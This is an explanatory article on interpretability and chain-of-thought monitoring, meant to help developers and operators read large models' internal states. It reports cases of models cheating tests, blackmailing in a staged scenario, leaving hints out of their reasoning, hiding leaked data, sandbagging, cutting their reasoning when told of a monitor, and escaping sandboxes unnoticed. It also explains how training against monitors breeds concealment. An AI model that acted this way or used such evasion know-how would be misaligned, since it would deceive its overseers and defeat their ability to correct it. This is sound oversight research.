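# Interpretability methods for reporting the internal states of large AI models to developers and operators

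## What an internal state is and who can read it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it turns input into output, it computes long lists of numbers, which are its internal state. Anything the model has worked out about its situation, its task or its next step must be somewhere in these numbers. Nobody can read them just by looking, so researchers have built methods that turn them into reports, meaning statements, scores or displays that a person can understand. The readers of these reports are mostly developers and operators. Developers train a model and hold its weights, which are numbers set by training that stay the same from one run to the next. Operators run or rent a model and are responsible for what it does.

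Observing what a model does takes less work than examining its internal states, and for many purposes it is enough. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a sound procedure and the other on a brittle shortcut. Behaviour alone will not distinguish them until the shortcut fails.

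In a hypothetical case, a software company rents a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a payment module. Two hours later the agent writes that all tests pass. The company, as the operator, wants to know whether the model believes this, whether it repaired the code or took a shortcut that only satisfies the tests, and whether it thinks it is being tested, since good conduct under test may not carry over to ordinary work. "Believes" here means that the model's internal numbers carry the information that the tests passed, and that what it writes depends on that information.

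Researchers have reported real examples of the last two worries. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a task in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. After an honest attempt proved too slow, the model noticed a mathematical property that all the test inputs shared and wrote code that exploited it. The code passed the tests but did not work in general. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that a model suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The 26% figure is an estimate because it comes from a copy of the model trained to describe activations in sentences, which are sometimes wrong.

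### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the invented agent has written "All 212 tests" and is about to produce the next token. The model looks up the token "tests" in a table and gets its embedding, a vector (list) of thousands of numbers that is the same in every context. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

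Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" vector at each position so far. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector it adds to the stream. The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time: it expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in that list separately, and shrinks the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the vector *h* into a new one like this:

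*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The vector at any depth is thus the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. If "1 failed" appears much earlier in the agent's log, only attention can carry that information to the position of "tests".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). For example, "passed" might get a probability of 0.9 and "failed" 0.02. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process starts again.

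An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position. A 50,000-token transcript produces four million activations in an 80-layer model. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than the current token, and at the last layer it is a prediction of the next token. Most of what the model infers but never writes down is in the layers between.

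### Directions and superposition

Having the numbers does not help much by itself. When Anthropic examined an earlier Claude model in 2024, it described the internal state as a long list of numbers without clear meaning, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron many concepts. (A neuron is a single place in such a list, usually in the longer list inside an MLP.)

A direction in the space of all possible activations often represents a concept, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In the emotion study, Anthropic's researchers chose 171 words for emotions, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one, ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. From these they extracted a vector for each emotion, which gives its direction. To measure how strongly an emotion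 is present in a new activation, one takes the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The researchers then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose rose towards a lethal one, the reading for "afraid" went up and the reading for "calm" went down, even without any word for fear in the message.

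Researchers dispute how far this picture holds. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that every concept has a direction, while the weak version says that only some do. The evidence that Barez and colleagues collect favours the weak version. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms. A low reading on one direction is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

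A model seems to need many more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. According to the superposition hypothesis, concepts share the same numbers, with directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. For example, two numbers can store three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). When A alone is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with A and −0.5 with B and C, so anyone who knows the three directions can tell which concept is present. The first number alone isn't enough, because it is −0.5 for both B and C.

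But crowding causes interference. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for A falls to 0.5, the same as for A alone at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once, and the interference is far milder with thousands of dimensions instead of two.

This is why a single neuron is often a poor unit of report. If a display told the operator of the coding agent that neuron 4,117 was unusually active, the cause might be a failed test, a French surname or a closing bracket. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which gave the idea its present form, studied small artificial networks in which some neurons responded to one feature and others to several, much as in real models. The paper describes superposition and polysemantic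 neurons as likely to occur in real models too, but treats the exact geometry as much less certain to carry over. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This matters little to the reader of a report, because the neuron is mixed either way. A single coordinate of the residual stream is an even worse unit of report than a neuron, because an MLP treats each of its neurons separately, whereas nothing in the residual stream distinguishes a coordinate from any other direction in the space.

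### Reading an activation and changing it

One can read an activation by recording the vector and computing something from it, such as a score on a known direction or a list of related words. One can also alter the vector while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

Reading a model's activations shows that they contain certain information, but not whether the model uses it. The *Global Workspace* study tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with several tasks for each. For the Spanish passages, the researchers could read the word "Spanish" in the activations during every task. They then replaced the part of the activation along the "Spanish" direction with an equal part along the "French" direction. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked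 to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have used the passage's language in both tasks, but only the first depended on this particular representation of it. Reading the activations alone would not have revealed this difference, because "Spanish" was readable in both tasks.

Steering is the simplest change. It replaces *h* with *h* + *αv* at chosen layers and positions, where *v* is a direction and *α* is the strength. A negative *α* weakens the concept. In the coding tasks, Anthropic's researchers had seen the reading for "desperate" rise after each failed attempt and peak when the model considered cheating. This was only a correlation, and desperation might have been a by-product of failure that didn't influence what the model did next. They tested this by steering the model on a set of similar tasks. It cheated more often when steered towards "desperate"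 and less often when steered towards "calm". In some of the runs with added desperation, the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so an operator reading it would have found no sign of the state that was driving the cheating.

Patching takes the replacement activation from another run instead of from a chosen direction. Suppose the invented agent runs on two transcripts that differ in one line of the log, which shows 212 tests passing in the first and 211 passing and one failing in the second. The agent reports success in the first run and a failure in the second. A researcher then records a middle-layer activation at the word "tests" in the first run, writes it into the second run at the same place, and lets the second run continue. If the agent now reports success, that activation carried information on which its statement depends. If it still reports a failure, the information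 reached the output through other activations. If the agent had reported success in both runs before patching, its statement did not depend on the log, and comparing the two outputs would have shown this without access to the model's internals.

The same is true of inferences that the model never writes down. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but *Global Workspace* read it in the model's middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

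*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the case when it credits patching with "definitive causal claims". A successful patch shows that one activation matters to one output on the prompts tested, and other pathways may matter as much. A failed patch is even weaker evidence, because later layers sometimes compensate for an altered component. Steering results also depend on the strength of the push. A moderate push towards "anger" made an early version of Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail an executive in a staged scenario, but a hard push made it expose his affair to the whole company, which threw away the leverage. Perhaps neither result shows what anger does at its natural strength. Still, changing an activation can show that the output depends on it, which reading the activation alone cannot do.

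Patching takes a lot of computation because it needs a full run of the model for each component tested. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients (how sensitive the output is to each number) and then patch only the promising components to confirm the estimates.

### Who has access

The developer can do all of this because it holds the weights. It can run the model on any transcript and record or alter any activation. A skilled operator that runs a model with published weights on its own machines can do the same.

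Outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or bad conduct on behalf of the developer, a government or the public. For now, the developer decides how much access they get, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access, which includes activations, gradients and the right to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives a limited view of the internals. Evaluators often get only black-box access. One reason is that even next-token probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think that most of the risk is manageable, for example through an interface that lets evaluators run some white-box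 tools without holding the weights.

An operator who rents a model usually sees only its text, and not all of it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, customers never receive this reasoning in its raw form. They can get a summary written by a different model, but with recent models they have to request it. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software cannot open and must return unchanged on the next turn. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning text from customers, though it charges them for the reasoning tokens.

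The company in the invented case has the agent's statement, a record of the commands it ran, the changed files and perhaps a summary. It can run the tests again and have an engineer read the code, which may well expose a shortcut. But it cannot look up what the model represented when it wrote "all tests pass", or whether the model represented the job as a test. The developer could, by running the same weights over the same transcript, including the hidden reasoning, if it had kept that reasoning and knew which version of the model answered. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several problems for evaluators, including providers that switch to a compressed or weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone.

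## What a report to an operator must contain

The company that rented the coding agent must now decide whether to deploy the repaired payment module. Suppose the agent fixed a rounding error by rounding every refund to two decimal places. That is right for euros but wrong for yen, which has no smaller unit. All 212 tests pass because they use only euros. If the model overlooked other currencies, the company needs better tests. But if it noticed that the tests covered only euros and wrote code to match, the company has reason to doubt the agent's other work too.

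Software practitioners already look for this kind of information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 67.0% said they check an agent's reasoning or logs, and 62.6% had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing. Yet 73.0% believed they fully understood how agents behave, so at least a third must have reported both full understanding and doubt. One interviewee, by contrast, said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

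### Six kinds of content

A list of the concepts active in a model would not tell the company enough. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition leaves open whether the model takes it to be true, aims at it or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal: a system that lists a model's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence over time, each attached to a stated proposition. For the payment agent, part of such a log might look like this:

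In an example report, the model has 0.95 confidence that the tests check refunds only in euros, and 0.7 confidence that two decimal places is wrong for yen. Its goal is for all 212 tests to pass, and its action is to round every refund to two decimal places.

The log doesn't depend on the model having a mind. In Chalmers's loose sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. But a complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Somebody has to choose the entries, and the choice should depend on the decision the operator has to make. The payment case suggests six kinds of entry.

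The report must describe how the model represents its situation and its user. An agent might treat the module it is working on as a live system or an exercise, and the source of its instructions as an engineer or an automated grader. Sometimes the model writes down its interpretation. Otherwise, the transcript shows what information the model had, but is not enough to determine how the model interpreted it. The same problem arises with permission. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email. A record of tool calls does not show whether the user endorsed the email or the agent inferred from indirect evidence that the user wanted it sent. Even an explicit approval in the transcript doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

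The company also needs to know what the model believes, not just what it says. If the log had shown 211 passes and one failure, the transcript alone would have proved the claim "all 212 tests pass" false. But it would not have shown whether the model missed the failure or noticed it and wrote the opposite. An operator would treat the first as carelessness and the second as deception, and would need evidence from the model's activations to tell them apart.

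Goals and plans are easy to confuse. Agents often write out a plan, which anyone can compare with the commands that followed, but people don't always do so. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they relied heavily on the plan when reviewing an agent's work, assuming the agent had followed it. Even an agent that follows its plan exactly may have a goal that the plan doesn't reveal. "Edit the rounding function, then run the tests" could be the plan of an agent that aims at correct refunds or of one that aims at passing tests. The two behave differently only where a shortcut exists. A developer can stage such situations and watch what the agent does, though a model that recognises that a situation is staged may behave better than usual.

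Experiments from the outside can settle a good deal about what caused a particular decision. The company could add a yen test and rerun the agent from the start, doing several runs with and without the test because the output varies by chance. If the agent now handles yen correctly, its earlier code probably depended on what the tests covered. This still doesn't show what the model inferred from the tests when it wrote the code, and asking the agent is an unreliable way to find out. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and so confident that "you don't get to know". That is one person's estimate, but it illustrates how hard it can be to tell wrong explanations from right ones.

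The model's text may not show how confident the model is. Its final message can be "refund rounding fixed" whether its confidence is 0.55 or 0.99. An operator can roughly estimate confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. This will miss any doubt that the model represents internally but that never changes its answer.

Finally, the provider may replace the model with a newer version, and the company would want to know what the extra training changed. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because they hold it even while asleep. One transcript can't reveal a standing tendency. Running both versions on a thousand tasks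 will reveal the differences those tasks bring out, but not a change that appears only under some rare condition. That change must be somewhere in the weights, but it may be hard to find there.

Access to a model's internal states does not answer these questions by itself, because somebody still has to decide what a given pattern of numbers represents. Philosophers have two main criteria. By the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a pattern that appears whenever the tests use only euros would represent that fact. By the second, the pattern represents that fact if the model's later steps use it as a sign that the tests use only euros. Chalmers notes that the information criterion works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts, while the use criterion often leaves the content indeterminate, so theories increasingly combine them. An entry such as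 "Goal: all 212 tests pass" therefore needs evidence both from reading the activations and from observing what happens when they are changed.

### What existing standards ask for

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out three levels of information to give operators about an autonomous agent such as a military robot. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its prediction of the outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

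The levels follow a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels every time, since an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The purpose is "calibrated trust", which matches the agent's reliability, so more information about an unreliable agent should make people trust it less. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports some experimental support for the approach. In simulations with a robotic squad member and a planner for unmanned vehicles, operators did better as the agents became more transparent.

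The three levels cover most of what the payment company wants to know, but they include no check on whether that information is accurate. The three-level model also draws on the "beliefs, desires, intentions" framework, in which programmers give an agent explicit stores for each of these, so an interface can look up the current goal and display it. A large language model has no place labelled "goal", so a display for the coding agent would have to depend on what the agent writes or on somebody's interpretation of its activations. The agent could fill in all three levels with "Goal: correct refunds. Reason: the rounding was wrong. Chance of success: 95%" without any of it matching its internal state.

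The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to requiring such a check. Its researchers Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
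- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system works only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should answer that it found no bird.

Explanation accuracy is separate from whether the decision was right. The agent could repair the module perfectly and still give a false account of how it did so. The principle covers internal states only if they help to explain an output or process. If the model suspected it was being tested but the suspicion made no difference to its code, an accurate explanation of the code could leave it out. Because "process" includes a system's general design and documentation, a true description of how the model usually works might also satisfy the principle, even if it explained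 nothing about this refund function.

Part of the document is out of date. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could discuss its explanations with the user. Chatbots now do this all the time, which has made it much easier to produce explanations that people understand but has not made those explanations accurate.

Unlike the NIST principles, the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that deployers (those who use a system in their work) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system's instructions must cover its purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. According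 to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate, to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Both articles concern outputs, and neither requires anyone to tell the operator what a model represented when it acted. Article 13 requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", but this applies to the instructions for use, not to an account of a single run. Article 14 ties correct interpretation to "the interpretation tools and methods available", so one could argue that overseers of high-risk systems should benefit from improvements in methods for reading activations. It is too early to know whether a court would agree, because the duties do not yet apply.

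The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III covers only certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An agent that repairs payment software probably falls outside it, in which case these two articles would not entitle the company to anything.

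### What makes a report good

A report can have all the right kinds of content and still be false, late or unreadable. Reporting methods differ in which of these faults they tend to have, and they can be compared on the following qualities.

| Quality | A report has it when | How a report on the payment agent could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | it matches what happened inside the model | It gives accounting rules as the reason for the rounding, when the limits of the tests decided it |
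| Completeness | it includes every state that made a difference to the outcome | It mentions the rounding error but not the yen |
| Privileged information | it contains facts that the activations reveal and the text does not | It only restates the agent's commands |
| Calibrated confidence | its stated confidence matches how often it is right | Of the claims it makes with 90% confidence, only 60% are true |
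| Timeliness | it arrives while the reader can still act on it | It arrives after the wrong refunds have gone out |
| Legibility | its intended reader can understand it | It consists of 4,000 numbered features with scores |

Treating faithfulness and completeness separately is more useful than combining them, because every sentence in a report can be true while the deciding cause is missing. Some writers treat completeness as part of faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues quote one who compares a faithful explanation to courtroom testimony, which must be the whole truth as well as nothing but the truth. Researchers measure faithfulness mostly through experiments on cases where they already know something about the answer.

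*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates completeness from legibility by giving a model's written reasoning two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text, even if the reasoning is confused or has little to do with the answer. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer, so reasoning in a language the user can't read could still get full marks for coverage. A high coverage score shows only that the written steps lead to the answer, not that the model took those steps, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

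A model's confidence in a claim is easy to confuse with the reliability of the method that reports it. In the invented log, the model is 70% sure that using two decimal places for yen is wrong, but the method that produced this entry might be right only 80% of the time. An operator who sees a single percentage can't tell which of the two it is.

Reports can be timely without being continuous. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work, perhaps because they gave the agents small tasks and could review the results. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Someone interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds". *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) concludes that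 making the relevant information accessible at the right time matters more for oversight than exposing more information. For the payment module, that time is just before the company accepts the new code.

Whether a report is legible depends on its reader. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) quotes a builder of multi-agent systems who wanted to know "at every moment" what an agent knows when it makes a decision. That much detail could help a developer looking for a fault, but an operator with a dozen agents and a release due that afternoon couldn't use it.

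### A true summary that misleads

These qualities can conflict. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites several studies in which showing more of an agent's execution made its behaviour harder to understand. Chen and colleagues had already warned that more information on the screen means more work for the operator. A short summary can reduce that work, but it can also omit the fact the operator most needs.

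Suppose the company receives this message: "Fixed the refund rounding error. All 212 tests pass." The message is easy to read, and a check would confirm that the euro error is gone and the tests pass. But it omits the deciding cause, which is that the model noticed the tests used only euros and wrote the code to fit them. A full log would include this, but perhaps as entry 3,812 of 9,000, where nobody would find it.

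A report can sometimes leave out a cause. Phillips and colleagues discuss a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" and gives no reason for the warning. They consider the brevity appropriate because many people must understand the alert and act quickly. Knowing the reason would rarely change what anyone should do. The payment company, however, would hold the release and test other currencies if it knew the cause. A summary can safely leave out only what would not change the reader's decision. The summary "Refunds now work in euros but will probably be wrong in yen, which no test covers" meets this standard and is barely longer than the original message, although it still leaves out the model's goal.

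So choosing what goes into a summary is harder than keeping it short. If the agent writes its own summary, the goal that led it to fit the code to the tests may also affect what it leaves out. A separate model that sees only the transcript doesn't have that goal, but it can't report anything the agent didn't write down.

Reading the activations could fill that gap, but would make the report harder to check. The company can verify "all 212 tests pass" by running the tests, but it has nothing to check "the model noticed that the tests use only euros" against. The more privileged information a report contains, the more its reader has to rely on the method's record in cases where somebody knew the answer.

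## The model's written reasoning as a report

The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is the easiest report to obtain. Reading it takes no access to weights and little training, but operators get summaries instead, and these can be missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on long simulated hacking tasks and found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

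### Text that does the work and text that justifies

Written reasoning is informative because on hard tasks the model needs it to compute the answer. Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take when each step needs the result of the one before. The last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a token in the text, so for a longer calculation the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a rare opportunity to watch for an intent to misbehave. Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to, but this is only a habit that further training can change.

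Suppose the payment agent adds up 40 refunds and writes down each subtotal. If someone changes a subtotal and lets the model continue, the total will probably change too, because the model uses the written subtotals to calculate it. Now suppose the agent has already settled on two decimal places and writes that accounting rules require them. Deleting that sentence changes nothing, because it only justifies a choice already made. The two kinds of text can look equally sensible to a reader.

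Two of OpenAI's tests show how much the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer can vary. In one, researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, so the text had contributed nothing. In the other, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem during a software task and hide the numerical answer in its code without alerting a monitor, a second model that reviews the first one's work. The researchers chose problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected the mathematics every time.

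### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a known cause to the prompt. For example, a model might pick C in 20 out of 100 runs of a multiple-choice question. When researchers add a line stating that a professor favours C, the model picks C in 80 out of 100 runs. About 20 of those 80 would have been C anyway, so the hint changed the answer in roughly 60. If the reasoning mentions relying on the professor in 15 runs, it discloses the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint changed the answer.

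*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention a bias in the prompt when they explain their answers. The prompts either contained worked examples arranged so that the right answer was always A, or had the user suggest an answer. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, one mentioned the bias.

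Those models had no special training in reasoning before they answered. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic repeated the exercise with two models that had this training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained a model on tasks where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The model learned to use the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the task sets it mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

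A low rate of disclosure on hints does not mean that a model would leave a long, complicated plan out of its written reasoning just as often. Copying a suggested answer takes almost no computation, so the model can do it without writing about it. The hint test does fit the yen problem rather well, since noticing that every test uses euros is also a small step.

Newer models still leave hints out of their written reasoning. In one set of health questions from OpenAI's current tests, the planted change is apparently a patient's opinion. It shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When they did, an operator who read only the reasoning would have missed the influence.

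### Scoring monitorability

A hint test checks whether the text names a cause. Someone overseeing an agent may need only enough evidence to work out what the agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI measures something narrower, which is whether a monitor can infer a particular property of the model's behaviour from its written reasoning.

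Its evaluation suite comes from Guan and colleagues, who built it at OpenAI in 2025. The model does a task, the monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare that answer with what they know to be true. The questions come in three kinds. Some ask whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took, on problems that only a few methods can solve. The rest ask about a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats its tests. The score combines two rates:

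g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no honest runs, and one that flags runs at random half the time scores 0.25.

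The score belongs to the model and the monitor together, so a better monitor can raise it without any change in the text. Anwar and colleagues (2026) separate the two with information theory. For a yes-or-no property *Y*, such as cheating, a prompt *X* and the written reasoning *R*, the information that the reasoning adds is

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *R*)

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the agent cheats on half of its runs on a given prompt, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always gives the cheating away removes the whole bit. If the text is equally empty in honest and dishonest runs, it removes nothing, and no monitor can do better than guess from it. Anwar and colleagues show that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to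 extract the information or may judge it badly. AISI noticed a possible source of the first problem in Astra, whose compressed reasoning contained more phrases of unclear meaning than that of earlier models.

### The decline in 2026

On this suite, Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra wrote less and often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, much of the gap closed, though not on the health questions just described or on a test of destructive actions. Astra's wording also contributed to the gap. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

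Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this is less reassuring because, in one test, Astra was easier to monitor because it hid its actions badly. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures in that test. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

Other tests measured what Astra could do if it had a reason to evade a monitor. They tested whether it can control its own reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters, and what it can solve without writing any steps.

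| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems it solves half the time with no written steps, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning catches, when researchers tell the model to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

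AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study, uses a broader set of tasks and still gives a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

The last row of the table concerns sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Sandbagging is hard to monitor because a deliberate mistake and an honest one can look identical in the model's actions, which leaves its reasoning as the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research that found monitoring can fail in this situation. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

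Most of these results come from runs in which researchers told the model to evade a monitor, but one comes from a test without that instruction. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor of its reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers added only that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning, including none in some successful attacks, and the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. In OpenAI's earlier study of control over reasoning, telling models about monitoring had made only a slight difference.

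OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. It released the model partly because Astra misbehaved less in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But this kind of monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions, and such monitors generally did worse on Astra in OpenAI's own suite. Astra's lower count could therefore be partly due to misconduct that the monitor missed.

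The trend extends beyond one company. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives figures for an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. With the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards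 off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### When training rewards good-looking reasoning

A developer who finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning may want to train them away. If the developer penalises the payment agent whenever its reasoning mentions fitting code to the tests, the agent can avoid the penalty by writing code that works for every currency, or by writing the same bad code without mentioning it. Leaving out the mention is usually easier, and the bad code still passes the tests and earns its reward. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so the agent will probably keep writing bad code and stop mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, which the developer could mistake for success.

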